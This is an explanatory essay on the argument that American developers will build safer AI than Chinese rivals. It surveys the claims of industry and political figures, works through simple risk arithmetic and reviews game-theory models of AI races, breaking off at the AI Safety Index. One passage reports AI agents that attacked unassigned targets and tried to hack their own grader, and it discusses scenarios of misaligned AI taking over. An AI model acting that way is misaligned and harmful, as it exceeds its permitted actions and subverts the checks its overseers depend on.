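# The belief that domestic developers will build safer AI than foreign rivals

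## What is the belief, and who holds it?

People who make the better-us-than-them argument about advanced artificial intelligence usually accept that the technology may be very dangerous, but they expect somebody to build it regardless. They conclude that their own side should build it, because their side will do the work more safely or use the result for better ends. In the most familiar version, that side is the United States, sometimes with its democratic allies, and the rival is China. Since 2023, a leading investor, a former OpenAI researcher, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an American vice-president have each put forward something like this argument. Their versions differ more than their shared talk of a "race" suggests, and several make only half of the argument.

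### Developers and dangers

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, put this lead at several months or more and called the estimate uncertain. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Anthropic also sees them starting to keep their best models to themselves.

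Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a recent incident involving Anthropic's rival OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

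Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop such a system. A network of hijacked computers would spread beyond the country whose developer let it loose, so loss of control is a shared risk, meaning that it endangers every country whichever one causes it. Americans therefore have a reason to care how careful a laboratory in Beijing is, and an accident in San Francisco would be no less harmful to them because it happened at home.

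### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. The rival will not stop if our side does.
3. Our side would build it more safely than the rival, or would use it to better ends.
4. So our side should build it first.

The list contains no country names. A writer in Beijing can apply the same reasoning with the countries reversed, and the founders of competing companies can reason about one another the same way.

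The premise about the rival has a weak and a strong version, which advocates tend to conflate. The weak version is that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes. Stefan Bauschard (2026) begins *The Race to What?*, a long criticism of Amodei's position, by granting that America cannot simply stop while China continues. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, Elliot Leavy (2026) raised the same worry in an article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

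The strong version is that China would keep developing AI even under an agreement binding both countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued for this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military supremacy is at stake. Each side would know that a few months' head start might decide the contest permanently, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to be tempted too. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He presented this as a forecast, writing of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the technology's importance. He allowed that the party might prove incompetent or might smother AI with regulation, but thought it unwise to count on either.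 The weak version is an argument only against stopping alone, so a case against stopping together depends on the strong version, which needs evidence about how Beijing would behave under a deal.

The conclusion also requires two assumptions that are not on the list. Being first must make a lasting difference, and racing must not add more danger than the better builder removes. Racing here means developing AI faster than one otherwise would in order to get there before a rival. Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and still think racing is a mistake.

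### Safer, or better?

The third premise joins two different beliefs with an "or". The safety claim is that one's own developers or government are less likely than the rival's to cause a catastrophe by accident or carelessness. The values claim is that the world would be better off if one's own side, rather than the rival, controlled advanced AI that works as intended.

The claim that domestic developers are more careful and the claim that they have better values can each be true without the other. A dictatorship might be extremely careful with a technology that could threaten its rule, and a free country might let its companies neglect safety. The two claims also concern different disasters. If an AI system escapes everybody's control, its builders' political ideals matter little because they no longer control it. If the system does exactly what its owners tell it, the remaining question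 is what they ask for. The values claim should therefore give little reassurance to an American who fears misaligned AI above all, even if it is true.

The safety claim makes sense only if the danger depends on who builds the AI. Amodei (2026) states this assumption more openly than most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who thinks the odds are much the same whoever builds it can rely only on the values claim.

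Advocates also move between companies and governments, and that changes what would count as evidence:

| | About companies | About governments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | American developers test and guard their models better than Chinese ones. | Washington would do more than Beijing to prevent an accident. |
| Values claim | American models carry more liberal values than Chinese ones. | An American government would not use AI for lasting repression, and the Chinese one would. |

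A good record in one area does not establish a good record in another. Anthropic's paper supports its safety claim with facts about companies, such as how few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests, and its values claim with facts about the Chinese state, such as its surveillance of Xinjiang. The link between the two is that the Chinese Communist Party has jurisdiction over the laboratories. That is a fair reason to expect the Party to obtain what they make, but it is little evidence of whether their engineers are careless.

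The values claim about companies has its own advocates. *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warned that the "encoded values" in Chinese model weights would shape how billions of devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. One can worry about that without thinking that any AI system will ever escape human control.

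### Competition that does not need the belief

Many arguments for beating China in AI don't depend on this belief. Some are about jobs, exports and the right to set technical standards, which countries also compete for in cars and telephones. One way to test whether an argument depends on the belief is to suppose that the rival's AI would be as safe as one's own and that the rival would use it in the same ways. An argument about export revenue would still hold, but the better-us-than-them argument would fail.

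By that test, much of what Washington says about AI is ordinary. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many examples. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wants to beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, warned that a country behind in AI would be behind in everything from the economy to education. None of these three statements depends on who is more careful, and only the mention of military benefits comes close to the question of whose values should prevail.

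It is less clear whether Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, holds this belief. In a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote, he ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He is arguing for racing while admitting that domestic AI may be misaligned, and he does not claim there that it would be safer than a rival's.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions what winning an AI race would mean if AI is only as important as electricity or the car. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander gives two reasons why an AI race might really have a winner. First, AI could at some point become able to destroy humanity, so it would matter that people who know how to align it, and care to, reach that point before people who don't. Second,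 AI could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes a lead of centuries overnight. Both reasons assume that AI is extraordinarily dangerous. Alexander therefore thinks it is inconsistent to dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology, and then refuse to slow down for it because there is a race to win.

He may draw the distinction a little too sharply. A technology that falls well short of a takeoff can still be very useful to a secret police, and a values claim could rest on that alone. But that claim would be about gradual advantage, and would not by itself show that being first matters more than being good.

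Vice-President JD Vance mixed the two kinds of argument in his speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), were that American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", that heavy regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the line that became famous: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

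Most of that is industrial policy, but Vance does make the values claim when he turns to foreign adversaries. In the passage that appears in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he says they have used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and promises to block such efforts. On another occasion, which Arbel and Tokson quote, he warned that an America that paused AI for safety might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." That warning rests entirely on the premise about the rival and the values claim. Vance does not say in any of these remarks that American developers are more careful, and in Paris he treated care mostly as a burden.

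### Values first: Andreessen, Altman and Aschenbrenner

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, stated the values claim bluntly in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that "probably the scariest" risk was that the Chinese Communist Party is also developing AI and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. He believed Beijing wanted to use AI for authoritarian control of populations. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he wrote, and the West does not. He ended the post with "We win, they lose", and Fortune (2023) reported that his remedy was for companies, scientists and governments to push American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance".

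Andreessen does not believe in the danger of losing control of AI, which makes the argument a dilemma for other people. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes at length, he wrote that AI has no goals, does not want to kill anyone, and is no more likely to turn on its owner than a toaster is. If he is right, careful developers have no catastrophic accident to prevent, and the safety claim is irrelevant. His case is entirely about what the Chinese government would do with AI that works. Someone who does fear loss of control would have to replace his reasoning about that danger before adopting his conclusion.

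Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more diplomatic version of the case in the Washington Post in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes much of it. Altman wrote that the world had to choose between a global AI that the United States and its allies advance, spreading the benefits and opening access, and an authoritarian one whose owners use it to cement and expand their power, with "no third option". He feared that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. He called for better security, much more infrastructure, a policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

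This again is a values claim about governments. Altman suggests that the democratic path is the way to keep the risks of AI low, but he doesn't say that American laboratories are less likely to lose control of what they build. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) also noticed how freely the "we" in Altman's article shifts between himself and the United States. An argument that democracies should lead in AI doesn't give readers a reason to think that OpenAI should. Werner also traced how the laboratories' message changed over two years from benefits for all of humanity to a contest between nations, and pointed out that the newer message is good at winning government money and favourable rules. Several of these advocates stand to gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but not proof of bad faith. Werner found deep conviction in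 the early writings of Altman and Amodei.

Aschenbrenner's chapter is the fullest statement of the three and the only one in which safety plays a large part. He begins by arguing that being first matters because of the power it would bring. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead and tens of thousands of Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could give a similar advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI speeds up its own development.

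Aschenbrenner favors the democracies because he fears that a dictatorship could use AI to make its power permanent. Past dictatorships all ended, he writes, in part because dictators depended on people who could refuse or rebel. Robotic police and soldiers programmed to obey one man would remove that check. He says he does not fear this merely because "our values are better". He claims not to know what the right values are, and wants a world that can go on correcting its mistakes. This position is stronger than Andreessen's because it doesn't require American values to be the right ones, though it does assume that an American government with the same technology would preserve society's ability to correct itself. Aschenbrenner admits that such power would be a terrible temptation for anyone and writes that he "dearly" hopes Americans would resist using it.

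He argued that safety depends on the size of the lead. With a two-month lead, the United States would race through the most dangerous period without any margin. With two years, it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment research. By the same reasoning, a two-year Chinese lead would give Chinese developers the same time for caution, so he is not yet claiming that one side would be more careful than the other. He comes closest to that when he says that China could overtake if it stole an American system and were willing to apply less caution. He still prefers an American lead to a Chinese one because of his claim about values.

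### Amodei's version, up to November 2026

Amodei takes loss of control as seriously as anyone in the industry, and has had to reconcile that concern with the rivalry with China. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, lists AI seizing power for itself alongside autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals using it to make bioweapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning of "real danger" from superhuman AI. Semafor summarized it as saying that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay thus includes both dangers in the argument, loss of control and misuse by autocracies, but the first calls for caution and the second for speed.

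Anthropic made both claims in a paper it published in May. It wrote that whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". It made the values claim first and at greater length, arguing that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that AI may remove that need. As an example, it said that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. For the safety claim, Anthropic explicitly compared companies, writing that growing concern about AI safety among Chinese researchers had not produced "safety practices on par with labs in the US". This is the plainest safety claim among the statements discussed here, and it comes from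 a company with a commercial stake in the comparison.

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei distinguished his view from ordinary competition. He objected to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, with the aim of spreading the American "technology stack" around the world, and said AI was more like nuclear weapons. He wrote that a country three years behind might be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Since AI might also make autocratic repression permanent, he argued that the most powerful nations should be democracies, or at least that there should be strong protections against such repression. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries and that, ideally, the whole world would eventually join. But he also worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either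 governments or companies, and he did not exempt American ones.

By September Amodei was putting more weight on caution. He wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", "while building it ...". He now wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while preserving the American lead. Dave Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but he doubted that the industry should be left to police itself. Bauschard instead criticised the values claim, writing that the grave danger to the world from a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would be in and how long it would last. He also asked why, if AI grows powerful enough to sweep aside industry, energy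 and alliances, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

In November Amodei repeated that a halt was neither feasible nor desirable, and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" means proving by its own conduct that careful development can work, so that market pressure pushes other companies to copy it. He denied that it means rushing to finish safe AI before others finish the unsafe kind, as many people had assumed. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

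The two statements are compatible because they concern different rivals. Amodei does not offer the safety claim as a reason to hurry against other companies, but he does offer the values claim as a reason not to stop when the rivals are authoritarian states. The distinction isn't absolute, however. In the same essay he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, which would give some advantage to having it early. He also concedes that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in front, and that being in front "accelerates the field".

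## If the belief is true, does it justify racing?

Even if American developers are less likely than Chinese ones to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that the United States should race. Racing makes the safer side more likely to be first, but it may also make both sides less safe. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect would have to be to justify racing.

### The condition for racing

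Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if our side builds advanced AI first, and *f* the chance if the rival does. The safety claim is that *f* is larger than *d*. Call the difference *g*, so that *g* = *f* − *d*, and let *q* be the chance that our side is first. Then:

total risk = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f* = *d* + (1 − *q*)*g*

In the second form, the world faces the risk *d* whoever wins, and the extra risk *g* only if the rival wins.

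Racing raises *q*, but haste also raises the danger. Suppose it raises *d* and *f* equally. Total risk then falls only if:

rise in risk < (gain in *q*) × *g*

If *d* is 10%, *f* is 20%, and *q* is 0.6, then *g* is 10 percentage points and total risk is 14%. If racing raised *q* to 0.8 without adding any danger, total risk would fall to 12%, so haste can add at most 2 points before racing increases total risk. If haste adds 5 points, total risk rises to 17%, even though domestic developers are still safer than the rival. These numbers are illustrative, and the real size of *g* depends on the records of actual developers.

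Even if racing made victory certain, that would justify at most 4 points of added risk here, because the rival's extra danger accounts for only 4 of the original 14 points. The condition does not depend on the level of *d*. Someone who puts the two risks at 50% and 60% gets the same limit as someone who puts them at 1% and 11%, so the fact that AI is very dangerous does not settle whether to race.

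The assumption of an equal rise also favors racing, since the side that decides to hurry is likely to lose most of its care. If *d* rises by 5 points and *f* stays the same, total risk is 16%, still worse than before. If *d* rises by 10, our side is no safer than the rival, so its winning would not improve safety.

The policies that people defend as ways to win the race differ greatly in how much they would change *q*. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the American safety bills then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1%. He put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one, which the extra cost would reduce to about 9.8 to one. That reduction seems unlikely to change *q* by even one percentage point. If it did, scrapping the rules would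 reduce total risk in the example only if doing so added less than a tenth of a percentage point of danger.

By Alexander's account, by contrast, selling China advanced chips would cut America's advantage from between 10 and 30 to one to about two to one. Chip controls can therefore raise *q* far more, without requiring any domestic developer to skip a safety test. Alexander isn't sure that safety rules slow America down relative to China at all. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to disclose how they protect their models from theft, which may help preserve the lead.

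### Adding the values claim

The calculation so far counts only catastrophes. If the values claim is true, there is also a loss when the rival wins and its AI works as intended. Suppose that outcome is 30% as bad as a catastrophe. Its probability before racing is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, so it adds 9.6 points to the 14 from catastrophe, for a total expected loss of 23.6. With *q* at 0.8, the total falls if racing adds less than about 7 points to the risk of catastrophe.

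The safety claim accounts for 2 of those 7 points and the values claim for about 5. With these figures, the values claim contributes more than the safety claim if the rival controlling working AI would be over one-eighth as bad as a catastrophe. This may be why Andreessen and Altman could make their cases without claiming that American laboratories are more careful.

A race that adds 5 points of risk now looks worthwhile, since the expected loss falls from 23.6 to 21.5. Anyone who makes this argument is accepting a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 14% to 17% in order to cut the chance that the rival controls working AI from 32% to 15%. Racing for that reason might be reasonable, but it doesn't make AI safer.

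Two people who agree on every risk could still disagree about racing, because they may differ on how bad a rival's control would be compared with catastrophe. In the example, the race that adds 5 points breaks even when the rival's control is about 18% as bad as catastrophe. People have disagreed about this kind of trade-off before. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance that the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere. Compton was treating even a Nazi victory as a small loss compared with the end of humanity.

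The 30% also has to account for how bad American control would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and would make a coup much easier. If American control would be 10% as bad as a catastrophe, the limit falls from about 7 points to about 6. If it would be as bad as Chinese control, the limit falls to the 2 points that come from the safety claim.

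All of this assumes that the rival does not react. If it speeds up in response and *q* stays at 0.6, the limit is zero, with or without the values claim, because both sides are in more danger and neither has gained anything. An added 5 points would raise the risk of catastrophe from 14% to 19%. Evidence about whether rivals respond therefore matters as much as evidence about who is safer.

### When safety is a choice

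In the arithmetic, each side's carefulness is a trait that haste reduces slightly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models it as a choice that depends on the competition.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

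A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards that rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

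The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and turning a loss into a win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut simply adds danger, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

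*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, it is zero at an enmity of 0.25, 50% at an enmity of 0.5, and 75% at an enmity of 1. More teams raise the risk at the same *μ*, and five teams with an enmity of 0.5 would face an 80% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when *μ* = 1, so that the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution:

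| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind knows it must cut corners to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studied the same problem for states and military technology. It found that more decisive races, in which a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, are usually more dangerous. When states learn about a rival's abilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close.

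The race between American and Chinese developers is probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's skill, because companies publish models and test scores. In that case, the winner's safety level is its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to 1. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a longer lead allows more caution, but halving the enmity improves safety just as much as doubling the lead. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise the safety level to 0.8.

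Enmity is the values claim expressed as a number. Counting a rival's control of working AI as 30% as bad as catastrophe means setting *e* at 0.3. The values claim therefore raises both the added risk that racing could justify and the risk that competitors will actually take. An argument for racing that counts only the first effect is incomplete.

The model shows that a team's past care may be a poor guide to its care in a close race. A laboratory that tests thoroughly when well ahead may do much less when a competitor is a month behind. The model cannot show that the safety claim is false, because none of its teams is inherently safer than the others.

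### A leader and a laggard

The United States is ahead, and a race with a clear leader works differently from one between equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely than the modest one to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. In the model, both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

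When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. In that situation, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by leaving the course.

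A bigger lead may therefore not always be safer. If an American lead makes a capable Chinese laboratory desperate, *f* rises along with *q*. In the example with *q* at 0.8, the lead would stop reducing total risk once *f* went above 30%, even if American developers stayed just as careful. A much longer lead might discourage the trailing laboratory altogether, so the worst position may be a modest lead over a capable and hostile rival. An American lead of several months could well be such a position, though nobody has calibrated the model to it.

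*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that safety research can increase the overall risk, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer can make states willing to use it. In one worked case with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can settle on leaving the technology unused. Further safety improvements eventually reduce total risk, and they do so sooner when enmity is higher, because the states would have used the technology anyway.

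### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument much of what supporters of racing believe. They grant that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking, may come soon and may let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. They argue that racing to build it is still in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

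They list five possible catastrophes. Misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse AI that works, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could cause society to break down, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems until they could not take it back. Solving the technical problem of alignment prevents only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and working institutions, which take time to build and are harder to build under secrecy.

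Most of the dangers on this list exist even if the rival races alone, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede, and the condition for racing does not depend on the level of danger. The list therefore weakens the case for racing less than its length suggests. They need to show that racing adds risk, and their best argument for that concerns safety research. Much of this research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if somebody can stop when it is. A racing developer has less freedom to stop. If development also goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in their own work, before the next one replaces it.

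Supporters of racing reply that researchers may need highly capable models to learn how to control them, in which case slower AI progress would also slow safety progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit for technical work, but doubt that it applies to legislation or diplomacy. It seems a fair objection to stopping work entirely, but it is a weaker objection to pacing, which would give researchers the same models and more months to study each one.

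Katzke and Futerman argue that if the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, winning the race would be more valuable but racing would also be more dangerous. The advantage could be decisive only if capabilities jumped very fast, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to keep up. But a fast jump would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous.

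Racing also gives the rival a reason to attack. If an American project might neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good grounds to see the project as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves Washington with a dilemma, because racing gains little lead if China can steal the technology, and China may use force if it cannot. War would be a further harm from racing that the terms *d* and *f* do not include.

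Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure about preventive war. They point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless activity. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

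Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then use the lead to establish safety rules for the world. The plan requires China not to attack while America pulls ahead, and then to give way to American pressure or be defeated in a war with acceptable losses. The American government must also want to use its lead for safety. The plan fails if any one of these conditions isn't met. Rendall and colleagues add that America might lose the race. If racing raises *q* to 0.8, China still has a one in five chance of winning, and the race will have made the world more dangerous.

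### If one side holds back

The best reply to all this is that restraint by one side only hands the lead to the other. If China will carry on regardless, a United States that slows down still faces most of the danger and also loses the race to China. Katzke and Futerman state the reasoning fairly. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States refrains, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares mainly about national survival will therefore build superintelligence.

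But the choice in that example is only between winning and losing. An agreement under which neither country builds the system would be better than building it, as long as the chance of China cheating and succeeding stayed below 10%. The table below adds restraint to the earlier example and shows how much the result depends on what racing is compared with. Racing adds 5 percentage points to both risks. If America holds back alone, its risk falls to 5%, China's stays at 20%, and *q* drops to 0.4. If both hold back, both risks halve. The last column again counts the rival's control of working AI as 30% as bad as catastrophe.

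| | Chance we are first | Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 60% | 14% | 23.6 |
| We race, rival does not respond | 80% | 17% | 21.5 |
| We race, rival matches us | 60% | 19% | 28.0 |
| We hold back alone | 40% | 14% | 28.4 |
| Both hold back | 60% | 7% | 17.8 |

For someone who accepts the values claim, holding back alone is the worst outcome, so the reply is a serious one. But a race that the rival matches is almost as bad, and holding back together is clearly the best. Suppose that America holds back under an agreement, and that Chinese cheating would leave it as badly off as holding back alone. The chance of China complying would then have to be above about 65% for the agreement to be better than a race that China doesn't match, but only above about 4% for it to be better than a race that China does match. These figures are again illustrative, but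 they show why a belief about how China would respond can matter more than a belief about how careful it is.

In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will race. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. For this reason, they say inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

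The threshold is low because of the payoffs, however, and a hawk would not accept them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. The question is close under the more cautious payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and then lower the value of racing alone because it may not lead to dominance. Racing alone is then worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better to race, because racing would leave it better off if the rival races and no worse off otherwise.

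Their case therefore also depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own and on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. They "do not take a stand" on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no such certainty exists. This is a serious limit on their argument, but a supporter of racing who replies that restraint only hands over the lead has to show that China's pace does not depend on America's. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

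It may sometimes make sense for a leader to hold back even from a rival that will not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make their AI completely safe. The pause slows a state down but does not take it out of the contest. With equally capable states, a winner who takes everything and little technical uncertainty, their equations give these results:

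- A state that thinks losing would be more than about 39% as bad as catastrophe should race even if its rival pauses.
- A state that puts the figure below about 10% should pause even if its rival races.
- In between, the state should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

A large lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If both consider losing the race 30% as bad as a catastrophe, the leader should pause even though the laggard will race. The leader's chance of winning falls to about 62%, but it avoids causing the catastrophe itself. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", since the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution. The result depends on the generous assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe, and nobody knows whether a lead of several months would give the leader an 88% chance. Roussel and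 colleagues also say that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited.

A country that wants mutual restraint does not have to rely on goodwill. Katzke and Futerman expect that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors could tell it apart from civilian AI. The second point is less convincing, because the leading companies sell their most capable models to the public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that goes too far. They conclude that deterrence could gain time but might lead to nuclear escalation, and that better algorithms would eventually make the large data centres unnecessary. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries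 in return. When the rewards of winning are high, this bargain holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share what they learn about aligning AI, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can do this without any agreement and need not give up its lead. In the original example, if shared methods cut *f* from 20% to 15% and nothing else changed, total risk would fall from 14% to 12%. That is as much as America could gain from a race that added no danger. The gain might be smaller if safer methods encouraged Chinese developers to take more risks, or if the same methods made their models more capable. But the claim that American developers will build safer AI is a reason to try sharing, because a rival that is further behind on safety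 has more to learn.

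## Do American developers build AI more safely than Chinese ones?

Nobody can directly measure *g*, the extra danger if a rival builds advanced AI first, but outsiders can compare how companies behave today and how their models perform in tests. On that evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are more careful than any Chinese developer, at least in what they publish, and their models are usually harder to misuse. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks no more careful than Alibaba. There is much less evidence about loss of control than about misuse.

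### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, outside experts grade the leading AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them
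- current harms, including scores on safety benchmarks and the company's record of serious incidents
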